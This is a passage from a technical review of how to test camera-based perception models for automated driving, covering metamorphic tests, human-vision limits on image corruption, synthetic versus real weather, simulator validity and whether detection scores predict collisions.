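Testers can run some contrastive tests without drawing bounding boxes, because they only need to know how the outputs should relate to each other. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and developed it for programs whose correct output is hard to determine. For example, a programmer who does not know the sine of 0.73 can still check that a program returns the same sine for 0.73 and π − 0.73. If the results differ, the program has a fault, but matching results may still both be wrong.

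*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reviews the use of this method on drones and cars. An early example is DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues published in 2018 to test networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. No single angle is correct, because drivers can take the same bend on slightly different lines. Zhong and colleagues, who adopted the DeepTest rule for images with added rain and fog, say it requires the angle for the altered image to be within a threshold of the angle for the original. DeepRoad, also from 2018, produced its altered images with a generative adversarial network, in which one network creates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

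The tolerance rule can let large errors through. If the threshold is 5 degrees and the angle for the original image is already 4 degrees off, the angle for the altered image can be 9 degrees off and still pass. Tests without labels can find faults in large amounts of video with little effort, but they cannot show that a detector meets a minimum recall.

### How much change a model should tolerate

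A fair test needs a limit on how much fog it adds, because no camera-based detector can find a pedestrian who has disappeared from the image. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases this limit on human vision and proposes that if a change does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's.

The settings of an image filter are a poor scale for this purpose. The same increase in brightness can ruin a bright photo and improve a dark one. The 2022 study therefore measures the visible change in each image as

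Δᵥ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. Δᵥ is 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image, and it approaches 1 as the image becomes unrecognisable.

About 2,000 participants then saw original and altered photos for 0.2 seconds each and decided whether each showed a car. The study covered eight changes, including frost, blur and noise. For each change, the tolerated range ends at the Δᵥ where the participants' performance dropped significantly. With artificial frost, their accuracy did not drop significantly until a Δᵥ of 0.84, and the share of answers that stayed the same did not until 0.91. These limits depend partly on the number of participants, because with more of them a smaller drop becomes significant and the range shrinks.

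Hu and colleagues derive two requirements from these limits. *Correctness-preservation* means that the model is at least as accurate on altered images within the range as on the originals. *Prediction-preservation* means that the model keeps its answers as often across the range as it does for barely altered images. Only correctness-preservation requires labels. Neither requirement sets a minimum level of performance. In the paper's example, a model with 33% accuracy on both the original and altered images satisfies correctness-preservation.

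None of the 13 image classifiers in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence. The requirements allow no drop in accuracy, so random variation would make even a model whose true accuracy did not change fail 95% of the time. ResNet-50 failed the noise requirement with a measured drop of 0.45 points and an upper confidence limit of about 1.5 points, so it would have passed if a drop of 5 points were allowed. Within the human range, the models trained on ImageNet lost only about 0.1 to 0.5 points of accuracy, while those trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, lost between 0.8 and 8 points.

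The paper also argues that prediction-preservation reveals weaknesses that accuracy misses, but its two examples are weak evidence. One is a ResNeXt model that ranked first for accuracy under noise and fifth of six for consistency. It kept 99.7% of its answers, more than any of the others, and ranked low only because its target was 99.8% while theirs was 99.6%. The other is a model called RLAT, which lost 4.8 points of accuracy on compressed images while changing only 2.3% of its answers. Accuracy on a set of images cannot fall by more than the share of answers that change, so these figures probably contain an error. The idea behind the argument is still sound, because a detector that lost 40 pedestrians in fog and gained 40 others would have the same recall despite 80 changed outcomes.

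A follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), tested the full range of visible change and found a larger gap between people and networks than earlier tests had, especially for blur. Both studies tested object recognition in whole images. For detectors, *Reliability Requirements*, a supplement to DecompoVision, proposes setting separate human limits for precision and recall and using the smaller one.

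Human vision is a reasonable minimum standard for a camera. It may be too low for a whole vehicle, since radar can detect obstacles in fog that a driver cannot see. A 0.2-second glance also underestimates what a driver who watches the road continuously can see.

### Generative edits and their traces

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses generative image editing to search for changes that make a model violate a requirement. The requirement is stated in words, for example that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in its lane. The search starts with 100 images on which the model behaves correctly. An image-editing model alters one feature that should not matter, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, ten times per image. A vision-language model then compares the edited images that caused failures with their originals and describes the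 differences, and the most common differences become the features to alter in the next round. The search found that teal vehicles caused failures, although nobody had listed teal as a colour to try.

On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. The highest rates for the vehicle ahead came from a driving model that turns images directly into steering and acceleration:

| Change to the vehicle ahead | Tests failed |
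|---|---|
| Green | 39.7% |
| Blue | 11.3% |
| Truck | 10.5% |
| Green truck | 25.5% |

The study also covered perception-only models. One of them, a segmentation model for Mars rovers, missed large rocks in 2.4% of the images with an added dust storm and in none of those with strong winds or sun glare.

These failure rates differ from drops in recall because every test starts from an image that the model handles correctly. In the fog example, the same procedure would start from the 950 pedestrians found in clear weather and give a failure rate of 4.2% (40 of 950), without counting the 10 gains. Berghoff and colleagues also test only images that the model first classifies correctly.

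An edit can accidentally change something that does matter, such as the traffic light in a requirement about green lights. Mozumder and colleagues used automatic classifiers to check whether the edited images still met the conditions of the requirement, and 93.4% passed. The worst case was the requirement to accelerate at a green light when the lane is free. After a change of background, 84.3% of the images passed and the driving model failed on 63.7%. Even if the model failed on every invalid image, the valid images it failed on would still make up 48% of all the images in this case.

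This check does not rule out that the model reacts to traces of the editing, such as odd textures or blurred edges. New backgrounds caused many failures when the model was supposed to accelerate at a green light, but none when it was behind another vehicle and was not supposed to accelerate. A model that slows down whenever an image looks strange would produce the same pattern. That behavior would not explain the result for green vehicles, where the model accelerated when it should not have.

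A control edit can show whether a detector is reacting to a missing pedestrian or to the editing itself. The team can remove the pedestrian from one copy of the street image and a litter bin of similar size from another. If the pedestrian's box disappears in both copies, the detector is probably reacting to the editing.

### Combinations of changes

Changing one thing at a time shows what caused a failure, but real conditions often change together. In one result from Berghoff and colleagues, 94.7% of the traffic-sign images were robust to shifting and 93.0% to scaling, but only 85.5% to both together. If the two weaknesses were independent, about 88% would be robust to both, so the combination was slightly more harmful than expected from the separate results.

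SeFaR's results on combined changes are mixed. For the requirement not to steer left in the leftmost lane, altered lighting caused 29.1% of the tests to fail and altered traffic-light poles 26.7%. Both together caused 51.3% to fail, which Mozumder and colleagues take as a sign that combined changes amplify the model's weakness. But 48% would be expected to fail if the two effects were independent. For the vehicle ahead, green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general, so the combination did less harm than one of the changes alone.

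Combinations of changes therefore need their own tests, as they do with shifted data, but a team cannot run all of them. With ten kinds of change at three strengths each, a scene has 30 versions with one kind of change, 405 with two and 3,240 with three. The team can start with changes that occur together on the road, such as fog with low light or rain with a dirty lens, and test a random sample of the rest.

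## Whether results carry over to real weather and untested conditions

On the matched scenes, artificial fog lowered the detector's recall by 3 points, within the 5-point limit. But the requirement is about real fog, so the team can use this result only if the detector reacts to real fog much as it does to artificial fog. If the team relies on tests in fog and rain for a car that later drives into sleet, it must also assume that those results carry over to sleet. Engineers disagree about how far to trust either assumption.

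### Artificial weather as a substitute

In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) call simulation the industry standard for testing automated driving because it is controlled, safe and cheap. A tester can hold visibility at exactly 150 metres throughout a scene and then repeat the scene at 140 metres, whereas natural fog drifts and thins during a recording. Simulation also provides exact labels, even for pedestrians hidden by fog. Testers can also simulate events that are too dangerous to stage in real traffic, such as a child running out from behind a van.

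The main objection is that weather changes much more than image contrast, and a filter that draws streaks over a dry scene omits the other effects of rain. In real rain, the wet road reflects headlights and brake lights, lorries throw up spray, and drops on the windscreen distort the image. Pedestrians put up umbrellas and hoods, and drivers leave larger gaps.

Fog also affects distant objects more than near ones. If visibility V is the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains, the share that remains at distance d is about

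C(d) = e^(−3d/V).

In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, a pedestrian keeps about 67% of her contrast at 20 metres and 20% at 80 metres. The fog in ImageNet-C does not vary with distance. A simulator can calculate how contrast falls with distance, but it also has to reproduce the glow around headlights and the moisture on the lens.

Omissions in simulated fog can make a test too easy or too hard. A uniform haze may leave distant pedestrians far clearer than real fog would, while an odd cloud pattern may confuse a detector that copes well with real fog. The team therefore cannot treat the simulated result as a cautious estimate of performance in real fog.

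### Scores in artificial and real weather

The most direct check is to score many models on both synthetic corruptions and real weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 26 segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. It measures each model's mean IoU on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium severity, and on the real fog, night, rain and snow images of ACDC.

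The table gives the correlation r between models' artificial and real scores. The last column, √(1 − r²), is the typical error in predicting a model's real score from its artificial score, divided by the typical error from guessing the average real score for every model.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 65% |
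| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 50% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 73% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 94% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 96% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that researchers do not need to photograph bad weather. That conclusion is too strong for a team with a fog requirement, because using the artificial fog score reduces the error in predicting the real fog score by only 6%. With 26 models, the 95% interval for the fog correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.65, so the true correlation might be moderate, but it is probably weaker than the correlation for snow (0.72 to 0.94). The weak result for night is unsurprising, since the brightness corruption makes images lighter. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presents the same analysis in nearly the same words, so it is not independent confirmation.

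Simulated and real scores can also be highly correlated but differ in level. Suppose every detector's recall is 5 points higher in simulated fog than in real fog. The correlation would be perfect and the team would pick the right detector, but a recall of 0.92 in the simulator would mean 0.87 on the road, below the floor of 0.90.

### Equal recall with different misses

If the average recall does match, the detector may still miss different people. Suppose a team records 1,000 pedestrians in real fog and rebuilds the same scenes in a simulator:

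| | Found in real fog | Missed in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Found in simulated fog | 850 | 70 |
| Missed in simulated fog | 70 | 10 |

Recall is 0.92 in both simulated and real fog, so the detector misses 80 of the 1,000 pedestrians in each. Only 10 pedestrians are missed in both, and about 6 would be expected by chance (80 × 80 / 1,000). Perhaps the detector misses distant people in the simulator and people in front of glaring headlights on the road. A developer who retrained it until the simulated misses disappeared might fix only 10 of the 80 real ones. If the simulator reproduced 60 of the real misses, recall could be the same, but the retraining would be far more useful.

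The team should not expect the simulated and real misses to match perfectly, because the detector would miss somewhat different people even in two recordings of the same real fog. If two real recordings share 55 of their 80 misses, a simulator that reproduces 50 is nearly as good as another real recording. Recording some of the scenes twice is worthwhile because it shows how much overlap to expect.

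### Whether realistic images make better tests

Teams can also translate simulator frames into photograph-like images, then ask people whether the results look real. People easily spot a car with a missing wheel, but their impression of realism is an unreliable guide to a model's behaviour. The artificial snow that Agnihotri and colleagues used looks different from real snow, yet it had the highest correlation in their study. A translated image may also look convincing even though it has lost a distant car, and Lambertenghi and Stocco list omitted objects among the known faults of these methods.

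The researchers tested whether 13 automatic measures of image quality do better. For vehicle detection, they ran the detector YOLOv3 on 1,064 pairs of images. Each pair has a real frame from the KITTI driving dataset and its copy in Virtual KITTI, which recreates some KITTI drives in a graphics engine. For lane keeping, they used 197 pairs from an indoor track, where the network DAVE-2 steers a one-sixteenth-scale car. Two translation networks, pix2pix and CycleGAN, made the simulated images look more real. The researchers saved each translation network at three stages of training, which gave six sets of translated images per task.

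For vehicle detection, only images from the most fully trained CycleGAN gave prediction errors that did not differ significantly from those on real images. For lane keeping, the errors on three of the six image sets did not differ significantly from those on real images.

The image quality measures were not consistently related to prediction error. Structural similarity, for example, compares features of the generated image, such as edges and textures, with those of the real one, so higher values should go with smaller errors. They did in lane keeping with the latest CycleGAN, where the correlation was −0.39. In vehicle detection with the latest pix2pix, the correlation was +0.26, so more similar images tended to have larger errors. No existing measure for single images had a correlation with prediction error stronger than 0.45 in either direction. Measures that compare whole sets of images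 sometimes correlated more strongly, but those correlations were calculated from only six sets per task.

Lambertenghi and Stocco got better results with a measure adapted to the task, using a segmentation model trained to check whether the vehicles, or the road in lane keeping, were preserved in the translated images. The measure's correlation with prediction error was positive for all twelve sets, ranging from 0.15 to 0.57 for vehicle detection and from 0.31 to 0.44 for lane keeping. Even a correlation of 0.57 leaves 82% of the error in predicting the model's behaviour, so the measure can help to filter out bad translations but cannot replace a test on real images. Both translation networks are old, and newer generators may omit fewer objects, but a team would still have to check that they preserve what its own detector needs.

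### Whether the model relies on the same evidence

A detector might find a pedestrian by her outline in a real image but by an unnaturally clean edge around her in a simulated version of it. The simulated result would then be a poor guide to other scenes. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for mechanism parity, which means that a model bases its output on the same parts of the scene in both images.

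For each image, an optimiser searches for a small change to the pixels that shifts the model's output by a fixed amount. The pixels that change most show what the output depends on. The method averages these changes over a grid of 16 by 16 cells, which gives a map M, and computes the distance between the maps for the real image r and the synthetic image s:

D = (1/256) Σ (Mᵣ,ₚ − Mₛ,ₚ)²,

where p runs over the 256 cells. A small D means that the model relied on similar parts of the two images.

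The study used 96 real KITTI frames and ten image generators. Each generator produced a synthetic version of every frame in the style of Virtual KITTI. Three fixed models processed all the images. One predicts a steering angle, one marks the drivable area and one marks lane lines. If similar outputs implied similar evidence, output agreement would have a strong negative correlation with D.

| Model | Correlation between output agreement and D | 95% interval | Mean output agreement (0 to 1) |
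|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | 0.10 to 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | 0.45 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to 0.02 | 0.12 |

The distance between a model's internal features, the numbers that its middle layers compute for each image, was no substitute either, since its correlation with D was at most 0.20 in absolute value for each model. On 60 pairs from two further scenes, the correlations between output agreement and D were all close to zero.

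These weak correlations could mean that D measures nothing useful, so Safaei and colleagues tested it on a case where they knew the answer. They retrained two copies of the steering model on images with a small patch near the top left corner. For one copy, the brightness of the patch indicated the correct steering angle and the road did not, so this copy learned to use the patch. For the other, the patch was useless and the copy kept using the road. On 60 new images, the researchers set the patch to match the original model's own prediction. Both copies then agreed equally well with the original (0.66 on the scale from 0 to 1), but D was 2.1 times as large for the copy that used the patch. That copy's maps also put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance.

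This control is the best evidence for the method, but it covers only the steering model, and a similar experiment did not work for the other two. The main results are harder to interpret because the outputs mostly disagreed (last column of the table), and few pairs were clear cases of a right answer for the wrong reason. A second way of computing the maps ranked the distances in nearly the same order for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87), but in a largely unrelated order for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). For those two models, the measured mechanism depends heavily on how the maps are computed. Generators trained to reduce D did not reduce it significantly more than a generator trained without that aim.

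Safaei and colleagues recommend the method for screening, which takes about 50 minutes for the whole benchmark. A large D is a reason to inspect a scene by hand, but a small D does not prove that the simulation is valid. None of the tests involved fog or a pedestrian detector.

### From tested shifts to other shifts

Even if the detector's results in simulated and real fog agreed perfectly, they would not show how it performs in sleet. In the largest early study of whether results carry over from one condition to another, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise, and others were natural shifts, meaning unaltered photos collected in a different way.

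Ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted how accurate standard models were on four newly collected, shifted datasets. It explained 83% of the variance on the least predictable dataset and almost all of it on ImageNetV2, which repeats the original test set with new photos. A classifier that does better on one of these shifts will therefore usually do better on the others, but mostly because it is more accurate in general.

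To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy typically reach. Suppose one model goes from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. If standard models with those ordinary scores typically reach 70% and 80%, the first model has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4, although the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

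By this measure, robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24). Robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool a model, showed almost no correlation with it (−0.05). Most special training methods did not help on the natural shifts. Larger and more varied training data sometimes did, but even the best such model reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one model trained on 300 times as many images showed no improvement.

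The correlation of 0.24 does not necessarily contradict the 0.759 that Agnihotri and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. The segmentation study compared raw scores in artificial and real weather, and a generally stronger model scores higher in both. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photos, and there is no obvious reason why training against blur would help with those. The 2020 result is evidence against the broad claim that a model robust to corruptions is robust in general, but much weaker evidence against using artificial snow to predict performance in real snow.

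A good proxy can also stop predicting performance once developers train on it. Some corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted performance on the new datasets better than others, but models trained on these corruptions gained no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. If a team trains its detector on simulated fog, an earlier correlation between performance in simulated and real fog may no longer hold for that detector.

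### Model families and retrained copies

Two studies compared models' ordinary accuracy with their accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photos of objects in unusual settings, and got seemingly opposite results. Across the standard models that Taori and colleagues tested, ordinary accuracy explained 95% of the variance in ObjectNet accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 retrained copies of ResNet-50 and found a rank correlation of only 0.22 between the two scores.

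Both can be true, because different designs vary far more in ordinary accuracy than copies of one design do. Let σ be the standard deviation of ordinary accuracy in a group of models and τ the standard deviation of everything else that affects shifted accuracy. If each point of ordinary accuracy adds one point of shifted accuracy, the correlation is

r = σ / √(σ² + τ²).

Suppose τ is 2.4 points, the spread that D'Amour and colleagues found between copies on pixelated images. Then r is 0.90 across designs if σ is 5 points (an invented figure), but 0.04 among copies if σ is 0.1 points. The other influences are equally strong in both groups, but the differences between designs are large enough to outweigh them.

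A team can therefore use the general trend to choose between detector designs, but not to approve a retrained version of the same design.

### Large pretrained models

*LAION-C* (2025) points out that older corruption benchmarks, built as shifts away from ImageNet, have become less challenging for models trained on huge collections of web images, which already contain blur and compression. The best models match or beat the best human observers on the newer distortions that *LAION-C* introduces. This is a large change from 2020, but the task is naming the object in a picture, not finding a pedestrian in traffic.

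In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, however, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into an embedding for other software to use. They applied nine kinds of everyday change, such as JPEG compression and altered contrast, and found that the embeddings were generally not robust. A shifted embedding is harmless if the later software ignores the difference, but they also report lower accuracy in applications and say their robustness measures can predict this loss. These findings are compatible with the results of *LAION-C*, since a model can recognise objects as well as people do and still give a noticeably different embedding for a compressed image.

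*CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that results at one severity may not hold at another. It applies image changes such as snow or a cartoon style, increases each in small steps, and records the point at which each classifier first fails. In snow, failures built up gradually, while in the cartoon style most came at about the same step. For some changes, the models also ranked differently at mild and strong severities. A detector that passes in fog with a visibility of 100 metres may therefore be slightly worse at 80 metres or fail abruptly, and the best detector at 100 metres may not be the best at 80.

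### A probability for the new environment

A team can estimate how likely a result is to carry over to a new environment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) first use test data to set a range for perception error rates. They then calculate a minimum probability that the whole system behaves safely if the true error rates lie within that range. Finally, they collect some data in the new environment and compute the probability that the error rates there lie within the range.

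A simplified version can be applied to the fog example, where the measured recall was 0.92 with an interval from 0.90 to 0.94. Suppose the detector is then tested in fog in another country and finds 184 of 200 pedestrians, which is again 0.92. If every recall value was equally likely before this test, the probability that the true recall there lies between 0.90 and 0.94 is about 70%. If the detector instead finds 1,840 of 2,000 pedestrians, the probability is above 99%.

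The method makes the assumption explicit, but it does not replace testing in the new environment, because it still needs data from there. Peper and colleagues tried it on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill, both far simpler than road traffic.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

None of these studies included a prediction about an individual detector made before anyone had recorded the real weather. A team could make such predictions by publishing, before the foggy season, the expected recall of several detectors in real fog, with intervals, and the kinds of pedestrian each detector is expected to miss. People who do not know the predictions would then record and label the real scenes.

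Supporters and sceptics of the simulator would have to agree in advance on what each result would mean. If ten independent predictions have well-calibrated 95% intervals, there is only about a 1% chance that seven or fewer will contain the measured recall, so such a result should persuade a supporter that the simulator is unreliable for fog. If nine or ten do, a sceptic should accept simulated results for similar fog and similar detectors. The intervals also have to be narrow enough to show whether a detector meets the required recall. An interval from 0.5 to 1 would nearly always contain the measured value, but it couldn't show whether recall reaches a minimum of 0.90.

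Failures logged in the field would test the simulator on scenes that nobody chose in advance. The team can rebuild 50 scenes in which the detector missed a pedestrian and count how many of the misses recur in simulation. It also needs to rebuild 50 similar scenes in which the detector found the pedestrian, because a simulator that makes the detector fail everywhere would reproduce every logged miss. If 45 of the misses recur but the detector also fails in 30 of the scenes where it had succeeded, the simulated fog is harder than the real fog.

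However, logged failures are a poor basis for comparing a new detector with the old one. Taori and colleagues studied a set of photos selected because one ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Among models more accurate than that ResNet-50, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 extra points on this set. A new detector's advantage over the old one would probably also look much larger on the old one's failures than it is on the road.

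The log also contains only the failures that a driver or another sensor detected. If the camera and the radar both miss a pedestrian and she steps back in time, the log has no entry for it. To find such cases, the team also has to label a random sample of the ordinary recordings.

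## Whether perception scores predict safe driving

Even an accurate estimate of recall in real fog does not show how often the car would hit someone, because some missed pedestrians make no difference to the drive while others lead to a collision. Engineers disagree about whether they can tell which misses are dangerous by testing the perception model alone.

### Testing the model alone or the whole vehicle

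In an open-loop test, the perception model processes recorded sensor data, and its outputs don't affect the recording. Every detector therefore processes the same scenes, and the tester can see what went wrong in each. Hoss and colleagues cite a testing framework from the US road safety agency NHTSA, which favours checking perception outputs as well as the path the car drives. The outputs show how far away an obstacle was when the car detected it, and whether the car got its class, size and position right. The path alone can show that the car stopped in time for a pedestrian, but not whether it detected the pedestrian at 60 metres or at 25.

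Open-loop tests are also fast. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) computed a detector's scores in about four minutes. Testing it as part of a driving car in the CARLA simulator took three days, roughly a thousand times as long.

In a closed-loop test, the car acts on what it perceives, and its actions change what the sensors record next. Supporters of such tests argue that the rest of the vehicle can compensate for some perception errors and make others worse. Tracking software, which links detections from frame to frame, can keep following a pedestrian who goes undetected in one frame, and radar may detect someone the camera misses. But tracking can make a small error worse. The tracker that Schreier and colleagues used estimates speed from the last two positions of an object's bounding box. With 20 lidar scans a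 second, an error of 10 centimetres between two scans adds 2 metres per second to the estimate, so a person waiting at the kerb may seem to be walking into the road.

Closed-loop tests make contrastive evaluation harder. If the car brakes slightly later in fog than in clear weather, the two drives no longer produce matching frames. The tester can then compare only outcomes, such as whether the car stopped and how far from the pedestrian.

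### Equal recall with different gaps

Suppose two detectors each process five approaches to a pedestrian. Each approach lasts four seconds at ten frames a second, for 200 frames in all. Each detector misses her in 10 frames, so both have a recall of 0.95. Detector A misses two separate frames in each approach, while detector B misses ten frames in a row in one approach. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres during each of A's gaps and about 14 metres during B's.

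If a tracker keeps a pedestrian on the list for 0.3 seconds after her last detection, none of A's misses reach the planner. Suppose she steps off the kerb when the car is 30 metres away, just as B's gap begins. The tracker first reports her as still standing on the pavement, then removes her from the list. When B detects her again, the car is 16 metres away. With a reaction time of half a second and dry asphalt, the car needs about 20 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 28 km/h. Without the gap, it would have stopped almost 10 metres short of her.

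Many trackers also wait before they report a new object. Schreier and colleagues passed an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames, which keeps the car from braking for a false box that lasts a frame or two. At ten frames a second, this rule would delay the pedestrian's return by another 0.3 seconds and raise the impact speed to about 40 km/h.

The position of the gap matters as much as its length. If B had missed the same pedestrian between 56 and 42 metres, the car would still have had ample room to stop. A team should therefore record recall, the longest run of missed frames in each approach, and the distance at which that run ended. If misses were independent, a detector with a 5% miss rate would miss all ten frames in a given run about once in ten trillion runs. Long gaps therefore come from causes that last, such as a patch of thick fog or a van that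 hides half the pedestrian. A requirement can limit these gaps directly. The lane-marking case study by Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, for example, sets a limit of 143 frames in a row.

### Detection scores and collisions in simulation

Schreier and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether detection scores predict driving. They trained eight lidar detector designs, saved each after 36 and 72 hours of training, and tested all 16 versions in the same simulated car, which drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The table shows the absolute correlation between each score and the number of collisions, and the error left when predicting collisions from the score, calculated the same way as for artificial and real weather.

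| Score | Correlation with collisions | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, near objects weighted more | 0.955 | 30% |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 42% |
| Average precision | 0.903 | 43% |
| Change in planned path, average | 0.770 | 64% |
| Change in planned path, end point | 0.653 | 76% |

The nuScenes Detection Score combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. The last two scores compare the path planned from the detected objects with the path planned from the objects actually present. They may do worse than the other scores, even though they include the planner, because a needless swerve away from an empty kerb counts as much as an equal swerve towards a pedestrian.

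These results support component testing, but they probably overstate its value somewhat. Schreier and colleagues computed the detection scores from the same drives in which the collisions occurred, whereas a developer would normally use a separate set of recordings. They also included half-trained detectors, which widened the range of quality, so the score may still fail to distinguish between two retrained copies of a detector, as with the image classifiers discussed earlier.

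Studies of networks that steer directly from camera images have found weaker links. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) reports that prediction accuracy and driving quality were "surprisingly weakly correlated" in simulation. Schreier and colleagues also describe a lane-keeping study that rejected offline tests for safety purposes, and a replication with better methods that found a closer relation. These networks output a steering command instead of a list of objects, and small steering errors can add up until the car is in a situation absent from its training data. The results are therefore weak evidence against testing object detectors on recordings.

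### Image perturbations at both levels

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, compared 32 kinds of artificial image change at both levels. They found 38 in the literature but left out those that made the road scene invalid, such as large rotations, and one that took too long to apply during a live simulation.

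The component test applied the changes to simulated street scenes and measured the IoU of SegFormer, a segmentation model. In the system test, the network DAVE-2 controlled the steering and speed of a car in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. In each simulator, the car drove ten roads at each of five strengths of a change, which gives 50 runs per change. A run failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. The table shows averages over the five strengths.

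| Image change | Segmentation IoU | Runs completed, Udacity | Runs completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright or dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Blending two regions of the image | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

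Impulse noise badly degraded the segmentation but hardly affected the driving. Snow barely lowered the IoU, yet the car failed 35 of its 50 runs in Udacity. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that every kind of change exposed failures, but zigzag lines only made the driving less steady, causing no failed runs and leaving the average IoU unchanged.

The paper reports no correlation between segmentation results and driving results. Across the 31 changes with published averages for both (counting raised and lowered colour saturation separately), the correlation between IoU and completed runs is 0.09 for Udacity and −0.15 for Donkey Car. An engineer could not have predicted from the segmentation results which changes would make the car fail.

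The low correlations may only mean that SegFormer and DAVE-2 are sensitive to different things, since the two levels used different networks for different tasks. They don't show that the car compensates for segmentation errors, because SegFormer was not part of the car. To separate the effect of the vehicle from that of the model, a study has to test the same model alone and in the car, as Schreier and colleagues did.

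Whole-vehicle test results can also depend on the simulator. Results from the two simulators had a correlation of only 0.30. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the simulators model the car's movement, although they also trained DAVE-2 separately for each simulator. A team that tested snow only in Donkey Car would have concluded that it hardly affected the system. The kind of failure also matters, because taking too long on a public road is a different hazard from leaving the lane. With raised saturation, all 27 failures in Donkey Car were runs that took too long.

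### Stop signs and stopping distance

A team can also test the perception model alone but take the pass mark from what the vehicle has to do. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, take this approach to a car that approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

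sd = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. With a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the car needs about 26 metres, and the study sets the limit at 25.55.

Five detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR), trained on the same general photo collection, were tested on detecting the sign in images from CARLA. The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of occlusion, for example by a parked ambulance. Another 1,056 added harsher weather and other complications, such as trees, graffiti and altered sign colours. At each distance, the researchers computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the five confidence scores. The detectors pass if μ reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign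 and does not fall below 0.75 afterwards.

Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather settings. The table lists three of the simulated cases and one drive with a real car.

| Scene | Stopping distance | μ at that distance | μ stays above 0.75 from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, ambulance partly hides the sign | 25.55 m | 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rain at night, ambulance partly hides the sign | 25.55 m | close to 0 | 12.5 m |
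| Clear weather, altered sign | 25.55 m | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Real road at 25 mph, person partly hides the sign | 19 m | 0 | 13 m |

In the first case, the car would pass the sign almost without braking, because it covers 13.4 metres in the one-second reaction time. In the second, μ rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car came 3 metres closer, and then recovered. In a real drive at 10 miles per hour, μ dipped in a similar way, falling from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres. It was back above 0.75 at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. The car could still have stopped, but a planner without a tracker might have released the brakes during the dip.

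The study uses σ, the disagreement between the detectors, as a rough measure of uncertainty. It was often large where detection was unstable. But on the real road at 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was within its stopping distance, so σ was close to zero. The researchers treat a low σ and a low mean together as evidence of systemic failure, but they could do so only because they knew where the sign was. Software in a moving car could not distinguish a sign that all five detectors miss from a road without a sign.

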